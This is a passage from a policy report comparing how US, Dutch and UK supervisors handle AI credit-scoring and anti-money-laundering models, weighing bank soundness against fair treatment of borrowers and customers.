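In June 2015 the agencies' inspectors general reported that the agencies had carried out only a limited number of simultaneous examinations and had no framework for handling conflicting findings. None of the agencies knew of any conflict in those examinations, so no bank had appealed. The agencies told the inspectors that their examinations overlapped little and ran at different intervals, and that they might be short of staff. By November 2020, when Johnson wrote, the agencies had still not issued the rules against retaliation that the law requires. He counted about 153 institutions that lacked rights Congress had given them.

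The lack of known conflicts is weak evidence that the two mandates were compatible. Supervisors who visit a bank in different years seldom have contradictory drafts at the same time, and they keep their reports confidential. Johnson adds that most large banks prefer separate examinations, and those that would like joint ones fear annoying their examiners. His reason for reviving the procedure was to restrain the bureau. He wanted the panel ready in case a future director took what he called a "hyper-aggressive" approach, and he gave little thought to how it might help borrowers.

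The council's veto came a little closer to being used in July 2017, when the bureau was finishing a rule to stop financial firms from forcing customers to settle disputes through arbitration instead of in court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017) describes a letter of July 10 from Keith Noreika, the acting head of the OCC, to Richard Cordray, the bureau's director. Noreika said OCC staff had reviewed the proposal for safety and soundness, and he asked for the data behind it. The bureau issued the final rule the same day. Insurance Journal (2017) called the veto "an untested legal provision" and reported that Cordray was threatening to go to court if anyone tried to kill the rule. The council never voted on a veto, and Congress repealed the rule that autumn.

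### When the agencies wrote guidance together

Supervisors did better at putting both concerns into one document. The OCC's 1997 guide to credit scoring had an appendix on soundness and compliance issues, so an examiner checking whether a scoring model predicted losses had the text on discrimination in the same document. In 2016 the agency set up a department for compliance and community affairs, and in a speech the OCC (2023) credited it with letting staff raise fairness "on equal terms to financial safety and soundness". The department's first head later ran a merged office for fairness, compliance and soundness policy. This is the agency's own account, and the speech gives no example of a model that the department changed.

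In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published guidance that shaped how American banks tested models for the next 15 years. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. A bank could easily read that definition to cover a discrimination scandal.

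In 2021 the three bank regulators, the CFPB and the credit union regulator jointly asked the public how financial institutions were using AI and how to manage its risks. Civil rights advocates replied that the agencies should define model risk to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers as well as a bank's losses. This small change in wording would have required every bank's validators to look at who was refused credit, as they already looked at who defaulted, and soundness examiners would have checked that they did.

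The bureau published two circulars on explaining credit refusals. The first, in 2022, covered complex algorithms. The second, in 2023, said lenders could not simply choose the closest reason on the government's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they had bought, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Prudential examiners had reason to welcome these demands, since a bank that can't explain its model's refusals will also struggle to explain its approvals.

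None of these documents gave a number for how much accuracy a lender should give up, so the central disagreement in the Upstart case was still unresolved when the agencies began to withdraw the documents.

### April 2026: a narrower definition of model risk

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text excludes generative and agentic AI, simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and software that follows fixed rules. A bank's rule of refusing everyone with a recent bankruptcy is therefore not a "model" under the new text, although it can affect one group far more than another.

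In its bulletin, the OCC withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guide, the 2011 guidance, the model risk booklet in its examination handbook, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The only reason it gave for withdrawing the 1997 guide was that the guide predates the 2011 guidance and discusses credit scoring practices.

The agencies also changed the definition of model risk. The Federal Reserve's version of the joint text defines it as "the potential for adverse financial consequences". The word "financial" is new, and the list of harms no longer includes reputation. A week earlier, the OCC and the FDIC had published a rule ending their supervision of reputation risk. The new definition is the opposite of what the civil rights advocates had asked for in 2021.

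Under the new guidance, how closely a bank should oversee a model depends on the model's exposure, which the bank can measure by portfolio size, and its purpose. Models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements rank higher for purpose. A model deemed immaterial on both counts may need little more than monitoring.

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets has a $200 million book of personal loans, and its model wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year who would each have repaid a $10,000 loan. At a profit margin of 5 percent, the bank forgoes about $1 million a year, or 0.002 percent of its assets, a figure that leaves out any harm to the people refused.

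The promise not to criticize banks for ignoring the guidance is a smaller change than it appears, because an OCC rule already barred examiners from criticizing a bank for "non-compliance" with any guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of good practice. CustomsMobile, which reproduces federal regulations, still listed that rule in late August 2026. The rule also allows examiners to criticize practices that could harm consumers, so they could still criticize a bank over a harmful credit model, but it does not require them to look for one.

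The OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examinations. Critics mostly complained that the guidance left out the newest systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that a policy against unapproved AI tools proves nothing unless a bank can show auditors that employees follow it. Harker (2026) was more relaxed, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Both pieces are about control of the technology, and neither argument would help a refused applicant much.

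### Disparate impact leaves the credit rules

The consumer side of the argument changed at the same time. In April 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bank Regulator Stops Hunting for Unintentional Bias Under Trump*, the OCC told staff in an internal email on June 25 to rely solely on disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination. Examiners would have to find overt acts of discrimination instead of running statistics on a bank's loans.

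Banks had long disliked disparate-impact statistics. A bank that failed to persuade its examiners could face a lower compliance rating, expensive remedies and a referral to the Justice Department. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* lists the banks' complaints, such as being compared with "peer" banks that had been in a neighborhood much longer. These are fair objections to some ways of measuring a lending gap, but they apply less to an AI model, because a tester can run the same applicants through two versions of it without using a peer bank, as the Upstart monitor did.

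On April 22, 2026, five days after the new model guidance, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under age discrimination and housing laws that contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The credit law has no such phrase, so the bureau concluded in its proposal that reading it to allow those claims was not the best interpretation.

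Consumer advocates answered in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the bureau had compared the Act with other statutes but neglected the Act's own language, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. The old regulation had instead cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted an effects test like the one courts used for hiring. The bureau's argument is fairly strong on the text alone, but not if one gives weight to what the drafters said they were doing.

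Better Markets (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, argued from the history of exclusion from credit. The Federal Housing Administration once refused to insure loans in or near Black neighborhoods, and before 1974 a single woman could need a male relative's signature to get a loan even if she earned more than he did. Those policies were deliberate, and the law still forbids them. They explain why Congress legislated, but they do not show that it also meant to cover unintended effects.

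Federal credit regulation no longer requires lenders to justify a gap in approvals or to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. An examiner who found an approval ratio as low as 0.60 in a personal-loan model would need evidence of intent or of a close proxy for race. Such evidence is hard to find in machine-learning models, because no one records an intention and even the Upstart monitor could not rule out hidden proxies.

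Lenders still face some legal risk. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. A borrower can also argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers unintended effects, regardless of the regulation. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so the bureau's new interpretation is less secure than its old one was. A lender with a cautious legal department might therefore keep searching for fairer models, even though federal bank examiners will not check whether it does.

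The government also stopped encouraging the main voluntary remedy, special purpose credit programs for underserved communities. In August, seven agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer these programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Upstart had proposed such a program near the end of its monitorship.

### August 2026: material financial risk first

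Two days later, on August 27, the OCC and the FDIC changed what their examiners may criticize. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that the new rules direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far they can look back at past conduct. The rules also narrow the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", the phrase that triggers much of a bank regulator's power. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies said they wanted to move attention away from concerns about process and documentation.

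There is a reasonable case for the new standard, since examiners have limited time and a bank with perfect paperwork can still fail. But good documentation serves both mandates. When soundness examiners asked for better records on a small credit model, they also helped the people applying for credit, and the new standard gives them less reason to ask.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked the regulators to scrap the higher bar for examiners' criticism. In 2020 she had pressed Upstart over its use of college data. This time she cited the growing risks AI creates for banks, which is an argument about soundness. That may be the better tactic with agencies that have just committed to focusing on financial risk, since AI-assisted attacks on banks could clearly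 cause material losses.

### November 2026: a framework for examiners

On November 4 the OCC published its framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence (SI), with an official notice titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework gives examiners points to consider but sets no expectations for banks. The agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Staff prepared the framework with the help of SI, and a human reviewed and approved the text.

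The framework has sixteen components and lists credit decisions first among its uses. But the OCC says in a footnote that the April guidance covers models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic models. So a conventional machine-learning credit model like Upstart's falls mainly under the April guidance. The framework matters more for systems such as an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents, checks them and recommends or makes the decision.

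Risk tiers depend mainly on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, and less on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists more factors a bank may consider, including whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers as well as finances, and whether anyone can explain it.

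These factors suit a refused loan much better than portfolio size does. Oddly, though, the bank may rate the risk partly by the effect on the customer if an AI agent refuses the loan, but if a statistical model refuses the same person, under the April guidance it looks at the size of the portfolio and the model's purpose.

The compliance component contains little new. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, SI does not change a bank's legal obligations and may help the bank meet them, but its speed and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation. A bank may consider compliance at every stage from design to retirement, and can vary its testing with the importance of the use. The framework suggests monitoring rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, which could help applicants whom a model treats badly in unusual cases. Examiners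 may raise any of this, but the OCC has given them no threshold for approval gaps, and since the summer of 2025 it has not let them use one to show disparate impact.

The agency presents the framework as a way to encourage innovation without favoring any technology. It argues that well-controlled SI can lower costs and expand access to financial services. Better lending models might let banks approve people whom older credit scores rejected, as Upstart and Zest AI claim theirs do.

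Later that month, Better Markets said the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Phillip Basil, who directs the group's work on financial stability, said the framework also omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

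Morrison Foerster's summary supports some of this. The framework mentions boards and the difficulty of explaining outcomes, but almost always with the word "may", so it requires no particular action. Basil's charge of inconsistency also has some basis. The OCC says that banks need not define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to accept) for SI, yet under the governance component the board may establish one. A bank can comply with both statements, but neither specifies how much risk to a refused applicant is too much.

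The group's own proposals include a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI and independent audits of lending models. The first would mostly reinforce an existing duty. The second resembles the Upstart monitorship, which improved the company's testing but could not make it accept a less accurate model. Auditors would also need a legal standard to apply, and the bureau had removed the federal standard for unintended effects in April.

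The agencies may revisit these issues in the request for information on AI that they promised in April. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee issued their own request. In its August reply, Better Markets (2026) told them to treat AI as a question of who benefits, who pays and who is accountable when automated systems decide whether people get loans.

### What the states can do

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks by number. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook for inspecting AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes its contents as questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many of these banks are too small for the federal model guidance to matter much, so the playbook may be the most detailed text on AI that their examiners have.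 The Dodd-Frank Act requires the CFPB to seek agreements with state supervisors on coordinating examinations, and in 2020 Johnson urged it to resume this work.

Many states can go further than examination because they have their own laws against discrimination in lending. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that the company's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan-default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to set up fair-lending testing and controls for its AI models and to report to the state. The same kind of college data had started the dispute over Upstart, in which a private monitor, rather than a public authority, had to bargain for changes.

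The settlement came before the CFPB changed Regulation B, so a state might not get the same terms now. States also have less access to some lenders than to others. An online lender such as Earnest needs state licenses, but the OCC supervises national banks, and states may not send examiners into them. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that federal law does not stop a state from suing a national bank to enforce a valid state fair-lending law. An attorney general who suspects that a national bank's credit model has a disparate impact therefore has to build much of the case from outside the bank, while the federal examiners inside it have instructions not to look for that impact.

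## Monitoring bank customers for crime: detection against wrongful suspicion

Banks also use models to check existing customers for money laundering, the practice of making criminal proceeds look legitimate. If a model makes a mistake, an innocent person can lose their bank account, and the bank is often not allowed to explain why. The Dutch central bank spent years pressing banks to catch more launderers, and during that time it lost part of a court case over AI. Government auditors later found signs of discrimination in the results.

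### From a score to a closed account

A Dutch bank must examine every customer for laundering risk and assign each a risk profile. Monitoring software then checks payments against what the bank expects from that customer. Older software applies fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above a certain amount. A machine-learning system combines many features of an account, such as the size and timing of payments and the countries involved, into a score. Some banks train the system on accounts that their investigators reported in the past, while others use it to find accounts whose activity differs from that of similar accounts. A score above a cut-off produces an alert.

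An employee then goes through the account and may ask the customer where the money came from. Unless the answer is good enough, the bank reports the payments to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), which decides what to pass on to investigators. The bank may also block or close the account. It must end the relationship if it cannot reduce an excessive money-laundering risk, according to *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken bij de naleving van de Wwft*, a 2024 study by De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank.

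A bank rarely finds out whether a customer it reported was laundering money, whereas a lender finds out whether its borrowers repay. A model trained on past reports therefore learns to predict whom investigators found suspicious. If they were too quick to suspect people who receive cash at religious holidays, the model will also flag those people too often.

### Why most alerts concern innocent customers

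In an invented example, a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its system flags 90 percent of the launderers and, by mistake, 2 percent of everyone else. That makes 900 launderers and 19,980 innocent people, so about 96 percent of the alerts are false. Innocent customers outnumber launderers by so much that even a 2 percent error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

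Human review reduces the number of innocent people reported, but they can still outnumber the launderers. If reviewers clear 90 percent of the flagged innocent customers and mistakenly clear 20 percent of the launderers, the bank reports 1,998 innocent people and 720 launderers, so nearly three in four reports are wrong.

The bank could instead raise the cut-off, so that an account needs a higher score to set off an alert.

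| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged, out of 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Alerts that concern a launderer | 4.3% | 12.3% |

The higher cut-off avoids investigating about 15,000 innocent people but misses 200 more launderers. A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

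False alerts may also fall unevenly. Suppose a tenth of the customers regularly send money to relatives abroad, and they launder money at the same rate as other customers. If the system, at the lower cut-off, wrongly flags 6.5 percent of them but only 1.5 percent of other customers, they get about a third of the false alerts, even though the model has no data on anyone's ethnicity.

### The pressure to report

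DNB supervises banks' compliance with the anti-money-laundering act, which the Dutch call integrity supervision. To an integrity supervisor, the higher cut-off means 200 more missed criminals. ING in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021 each paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle with prosecutors over serious failures to prevent laundering. DNB put many banks into long remediation programs with deadlines, and banks' reports to the FIU rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024.

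Those figures come from *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("large consequences, unknown results"), a 2026 investigation by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The auditors also scored the quality of each report from 1 to 6 on points such as whether it explained what was unusual. Average scores at five larger banks ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. Banks sometimes filed a burst of reports, often in a single day, and at one large bank the quality fell considerably during a burst, mainly because staff pasted in standard text. The auditors saw signs that DNB's deadlines caused the bursts. DNB itself said it had helped make banks so risk-averse that they did more than necessary.

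Nobody applies similar pressure against false alerts. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, can rule on complaints, but its rulings are not binding. In July 2024 it found that ING had discriminated against two customers by ordering extra checks because of their foreign surnames, according to DutchNews (2025). One case concerned a transfer of €100. ING has since apologized. The data-protection authority joins DNB's round-table talks on the effects of the checks, but few customers could bring either body a good case, because they do not know what set off the alert.

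### The ban on tipping off

EU law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported for suspected money laundering or that their payments are being analyzed for it. But EU data-protection law gives people the right to see the data a company holds on them and to get meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions. EU court rulings on credit scores have strengthened the right to that information. The anti-laundering directive requires member states to restrict access to the data where this is necessary and proportionate to preserve secrecy. Secrecy therefore mostly takes priority, but it is unclear how much a bank may still tell a customer.

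The trade magazine Computable reported a case involving bunq, an app-based bank in Amsterdam. The bank's monitoring system flagged a payment by a customer named De Winter, who asked to see the resulting risk profile. A court in The Hague ruled that bunq could keep it secret, because criminals could use such information to get around the controls. De Winter also argued that an algorithm had set the profile. The bank replied that a person had been involved, and the court accepted this. Human review, which may catch an algorithm's mistakes, can therefore also defeat a customer's claim to have the algorithm explained.

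Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, can ask the narrower question of whether the bank has shown enough grounds for what it did. In a binding ruling of January 2025, Kifid (2025) ordered bunq to reopen an account because the bank had not adequately justified the closure. In March 2026, Kifid (2026) let bunq close another customer's account over crypto investments and signs of improper use. This kind of review is probably the most workable compromise, since a bank can protect its detection rules but still has to defend the closure. It only helps people who complain, though, and they may go without an account until the ruling.

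### What bunq won in court

The same bank had already fought DNB over how it monitored customers. *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, describes the method and the ruling. bunq gave each new customer a "regular user profile" based on data analysis and AI. It might assume that the customer was between 18 and 60, made up to 150 payments a month and had a balance of no more than €10,000. The vast majority of customers fitted this profile.

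The law requires banks to find out why a customer wants an account, and DNB objected that giving everyone a profile was no substitute for this. According to Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB*, DNB wanted bunq to screen customers in advance using a fixed set of rules. It issued a formal instruction in 2019. bunq considered the approach old-fashioned and took DNB to court, though Dutch banks rarely sue their supervisor.

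On October 18, 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic regulation, ruled that the law requires a bank to establish an account's purpose but does not prescribe how. bunq could therefore infer the purpose from its profile and monitor payments on that basis. The tribunal sided with DNB on other points, finding that bunq had failed to investigate where customers' money came from and to handle politically exposed persons properly. The law requires stricter checks on these people, who hold prominent public positions, because of the risk of corruption. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists a further breach, over identifying the real owners behind customers, and attributes DNB's defeats to insufficient substantiation.

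Headlines accurately presented the ruling as permission to use AI, but the dispute was about what the anti-money-laundering act requires, so the ruling doesn't show that bunq's system was accurate or that it treated groups of customers equally. The ruling could help ordinary customers, because a bank that infers the purpose of an account has less reason to question them about it. A 61-year-old, or someone who makes 160 payments a month, would fall outside the example profile and might not benefit.

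A court reduced DNB's earlier fines against bunq in August 2023, and the two sides agreed by telephone not to pursue the matter further. But DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025) records a new fine in May 2025. bunq appealed in November, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

### Whom the banks reported

The best Dutch evidence on unequal treatment comes from the Algemene Rekenkamer. Its auditors studied 1,015 reports that eight banks sent to the FIU in 2023 and checked the names in 217 that concerned suspected laundering. Of these, 61.8 percent were about someone with a foreign-sounding name, most often one linked to the Middle East or Eastern Europe. The auditors considered this out of proportion to the share of the Dutch population with a migration background.

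The sample is small, and deciding what counts as "foreign-sounding" is a matter of judgment. The general population is also a crude comparison group. Banks must scrutinize payments to countries on official risk lists, and people with relatives there will make more such payments. Cases of labor exploitation may involve more migrant workers. A better test would compare customers who make similar payments, but the auditors did not investigate the banks and did not know what criteria the banks used. An AI model, a fixed rule or an employee could have produced the imbalance. The auditors found no explanation that accounted for all of it.

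The auditors' interviews support the same conclusion. Umbrella groups for mosques and migrant churches described more frequent and more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. They said banks also asked mosques about domestic payments, which a list of risky countries cannot explain. Hospitality has a higher risk of money laundering because it handles so much cash, yet 70 percent of 149 hospitality owners said their bank had not checked them. The evidence on religious groups is more limited because too few answered a questionnaire for the auditors to use it.

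The FIU's database is a state secret, so the auditors wrote fictional reports modeled on real ones. In one, a customer receives €153 in 14 small payments and explains that relatives are contributing to her sister's operation in Iraq. The bank finds no transfers to Iraq, keeps asking and eventually closes the account. In another, a bank suspects that a Romanian woman is a victim of sexual exploitation, reports her payments and closes her account.

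Dutch law allows indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, if it serves a justified aim. Catching money launderers is such an aim, but the auditors argue that the discrimination is justified only if the checks also work, and nobody has shown that they do. The eight banks employed about 13,000 people on these checks in 2024, compared with 64 at the FIU and 19 at DNB. The FIU did not know which reports it had never looked at.

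### What the authorities and banks changed

In a self-assessment in early 2024, members of the Dutch banking association mostly did not recognize the complaints and saw little or no structural discrimination, according to a minister's letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. According to the association's report, NVB (2024), 83 percent of participating banks had changed policies or processes to prevent bias, and half had received discrimination complaints about customer checks in the past year.

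DNB's 2024 study asked 25 banks, which served 98 percent of private and small-business customers, what measures they took against discrimination. It did not examine whether discrimination had occurred. Over half the banks reported no discrimination complaints, but research for the finance ministry suggested that customers who experienced discrimination often did not report it to their bank. Most banks relied on leaving personal characteristics out of their policies, and hardly any mentioned that a neutral criterion could also lead to discrimination.

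DNB then asked 26 banks what had changed and published the answers in *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025). Fourteen now had a definition of discrimination that covered unequal treatment as well as exclusion. Most had assessed the risk of discrimination in their checks, but slightly under half had taken no measures as a result. Banks that had acted had mostly rewritten letters and trained staff. DNB noted that more polite letters do not address bias that arises before the bank contacts the customer, and that algorithms can be biased, as people can.

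The conduct regulator, the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM), worked with DNB on the same problem. For the AFM's *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), five banks rated their own progress, and the AFM checked the ratings by reviewing documents and visiting offices. All five acknowledged that customers experienced discrimination, and nearly all had set up special programs. The AFM observes that harm to customers usually results from commercial pressure, but here it can result from firms' efforts to control risk.

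This is an example of two supervisors with different mandates working on one system, and its documented result is in policies and procedures. Neither report measures whether banks now flag fewer innocent customers. Both authorities point out that they do not supervise the ban on discrimination, so their recommendations are advice. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because its high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection.

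In 2022 DNB also announced that checks should match the risk, and that it would give banks more room to use machine learning to rate customers and monitor transactions, provided they guarded against privacy breaches, discrimination and opacity. The auditors found little sign of this risk-based approach to checks in DNB's supervision up to 2024. AML Intelligence's *Compliance at Dutch banks can be a burden for customers, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that DNB acknowledged in a later study that the checks could still be too burdensome for low-risk customers.

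Critics of the strict approach have largely won the argument in principle. The ministers responsible have called it excessive, and in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), finance minister Heinen said the new policy aimed to lighten burdens on honest citizens and raise barriers for criminals. He still defended the remediation programs because many banks had not had the basics in order. That is reasonable, given that criminals launder an estimated €15 billion to €20 billion a year in the Netherlands. He was less convincing when he said that banks were mainly responsible for applying checks in proportion to risk, since the banks had become cautious partly because of their supervisor.

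Two changes due in 2027 under new EU rules could make more difference. The rules will end the lower reporting threshold for Dutch banks, which now report "unusual" transactions while banks in most EU countries report only "suspicious" ones. They will also let the FIU give banks more feedback on their reports, which could eventually give the models better training data than investigators' suspicions.

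### The American complaint about closed accounts

In the United States, the loudest complaint about closed accounts has been that bank supervisors encouraged banks to drop customers for political reasons. In his August 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, President Trump objected that regulators could use "reputation risk" as a pretext for cutting off law-abiding people over their beliefs or lawful businesses. The OCC and the FDIC responded with the April 2026 rule against supervising for reputation risk, which took effect on June 9.

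The rule also forbids the two agencies to encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political, social, cultural or religious views (Federal Register, 2026). Its definition of reputation risk covers harm to public perception of a bank for reasons not clearly and directly related to the bank's condition (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits for itself in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026). In June the three agencies reissued 15 guidance documents without the term "reputation risk", including one on identifying customers (OCC, 2026).

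One objection is that a bad reputation can start a run on a bank. The agencies reply that when reputation has hurt a bank, the main cause has usually been weak capital, poor loans or a shortage of cash. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict failures once it accounted for its standard ratings of a bank's condition. This is decent evidence that the ratings were of little use for forecasting, but weaker evidence that the supervision was useless, because any failures that supervisors prevented would not appear in the data.

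The rule restrains supervisors but does not change the banks' own monitoring. A US bank must still look for money laundering, report suspicious activity and keep the report secret from the customer. The rule would therefore do little for a mosque whose Ramadan cash collections set off an alert, because the bank could close its account without any examiner having mentioned religion. The Dutch studies do cover this kind of unintended harm, but neither DNB nor the AFM can order a bank to reopen an account on grounds of discrimination.

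## United Kingdom: the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority

Britain now divides the supervision of banks much as Michael Taylor proposed in 1995, and British law gives the prudential regulator the final say when a conduct decision threatens financial stability. A single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, handled both prudential and conduct supervision until April 2013. According to the National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (March 2014), the government broke it up partly because an agency with so wide a remit had not focused enough on stability before the 2008 crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over the prudential supervision of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became the conduct regulator for about 26,000 firms, including all those the PRA supervises,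 so a bank that runs an AI credit model answers to both regulators.

### A duty to consult, but not to agree

Under the statutory *Duty of FCA and PRA to ensure co-ordinated exercise of functions*, each authority must consult the other before doing anything that may materially harm the other's objectives. The duty applies only as far as it is compatible with each authority's own objectives and its burden does not outweigh its benefits. If the PRA warns that a planned FCA rule will weaken banks, the FCA must consider the warning but can still make the rule.

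The law also requires the authorities to keep a written agreement on how they coordinate. They signed the current version, the FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding*, on March 26, 2024. In it, they promise to consult each other early on policy and to avoid incompatible requirements. Serious conflicts go to the FCA's chief executive and the Bank's deputy governor for prudential regulation, and if necessary to the FCA's board and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Committee. The chief executive and the deputy governor each also sit on the other authority's governing body.

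The agreement is less ambitious about examining banks. Because their objectives differ, the regulators "will not normally conduct supervisory activity jointly". The Dodd-Frank Act required American agencies to examine large banks simultaneously, which they mostly avoided doing. The British authorities made no such commitment and instead exchange results. The FCA routinely shares conduct findings that bear on whether a bank is prudently run, and the PRA routinely shares its conclusions about a bank's recovery plans, capital and liquidity, including its approval of the bank's internal models. Nothing the PRA routinely shares concerns how a model treats customers. The authorities also promise to offer each other any information of material interest, but for a technical finding about a credit model, this depends on a PRA supervisor noticing that it would interest the FCA.

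The authorities have agreed who decides what for one type of savings product, with-profits policies, whose returns depend partly on the insurer's discretion. A generous payout may be fair to policyholders but bad for the insurer's solvency. Under the memorandum, the FCA judges whether the insurer treats policyholders fairly, and the PRA judges whether the insurer can afford the payouts. The PRA has a separate power to overrule the FCA on these policies. A credit model raises much the same conflict, since extra approvals may be fair to applicants but costly for the bank. The memorandum does not mention AI or credit models.

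### The veto

The statute's wording for the general veto is *Power of PRA to require FCA to refrain from specified action*. The PRA can use it when the FCA proposes to use its regulatory or insolvency powers over one or more firms that the PRA supervises. The PRA must believe that the FCA's action may threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or make a firm fail in a way that would damage the system, and that a veto is necessary to prevent this. It can then forbid the FCA to use the power at all, or to use it in a particular way. Parliament later added a third danger, to the continuity of core banking services, but this addition had not yet taken effect when the authorities signed the memorandum. The FCA has no matching veto over the PRA.

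The PRA can veto FCA action on its own, before the FCA acts, and in a case involving a single bank, whereas the American veto described earlier needs a two-thirds vote of a council and applies only to rules. The PRA's veto does not cover the FCA's competition powers, and the FCA may ignore a PRA direction to the extent that obeying it would break an international obligation.

The PRA's veto almost certainly would not settle a dispute over a credit model. In the earlier hypothetical, Model B approves more of a protected group than Model A but has a default rate of 4.3 percent instead of 4.0 percent. Suppose the FCA tells a bank with £3 billion of capital to use Model B for its £2 billion of personal loans. The extra defaults come to £6 million. If the bank loses 70 percent of each defaulted loan, it loses £4.2 million, or 0.14 percent of its capital. A specialist lender with the same loans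 and only £200 million of capital would lose about 2 percent of it, and even that lender's failure would hardly affect the financial system. In neither case could the PRA reasonably claim that stability was at stake, so it would have to persuade the FCA.

The veto matters when the FCA acts against many banks at once or threatens a big source of one bank's income. The National Audit Office gave the example of misconduct that raises a firm's profits, so that stopping it could weaken the firm.

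According to the National Audit Office, the PRA had never used the veto as of March 2014, and no later use is publicly known. The PRA must give its reasons for any veto in writing, publish them and send a copy to the Treasury, which must lay it before Parliament, under the provisions reproduced in Better Regulation's *Further provisions about directions under section 3I or 3J* (2013). The FCA must also list any veto in its annual report, under the schedule to the Act headed *The Financial Conduct Authority*. The authorities can withhold publication in the public interest, so a secret veto is conceivable, but the lack of any published veto is decent evidence that the PRA has seldom or never used the power.

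The PRA's veto can have an effect without being used, if the FCA softens proposals that it expects the PRA to block. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The auditors recommended that the authorities build up evidence on how they had handled conflicts, to make later decisions more predictable. Twelve years later, the account of coordination in the Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* lists subjects on which the two had worked together, such as pay rules and incident reporting, and calls the coordination effective, but it does not describe any disagreements. In the PRA's 2025 survey, which 438 firms answered, coordination scored lower than supervisors' understanding of the firms or the working relationship.

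The auditors described one disagreement, over a firm's proposed board appointment that needed the approval of both authorities. The PRA was inclined to approve it, and the FCA's authorization team was inclined to refuse. An FCA review committee decided there was too little evidence for a refusal, and the FCA consented. The FCA therefore changed course after the disagreement, but the committee's reason was the lack of evidence, not financial stability. The case concerned a person, and no comparable case involving a model is on record.

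### One credit model under two rulebooks

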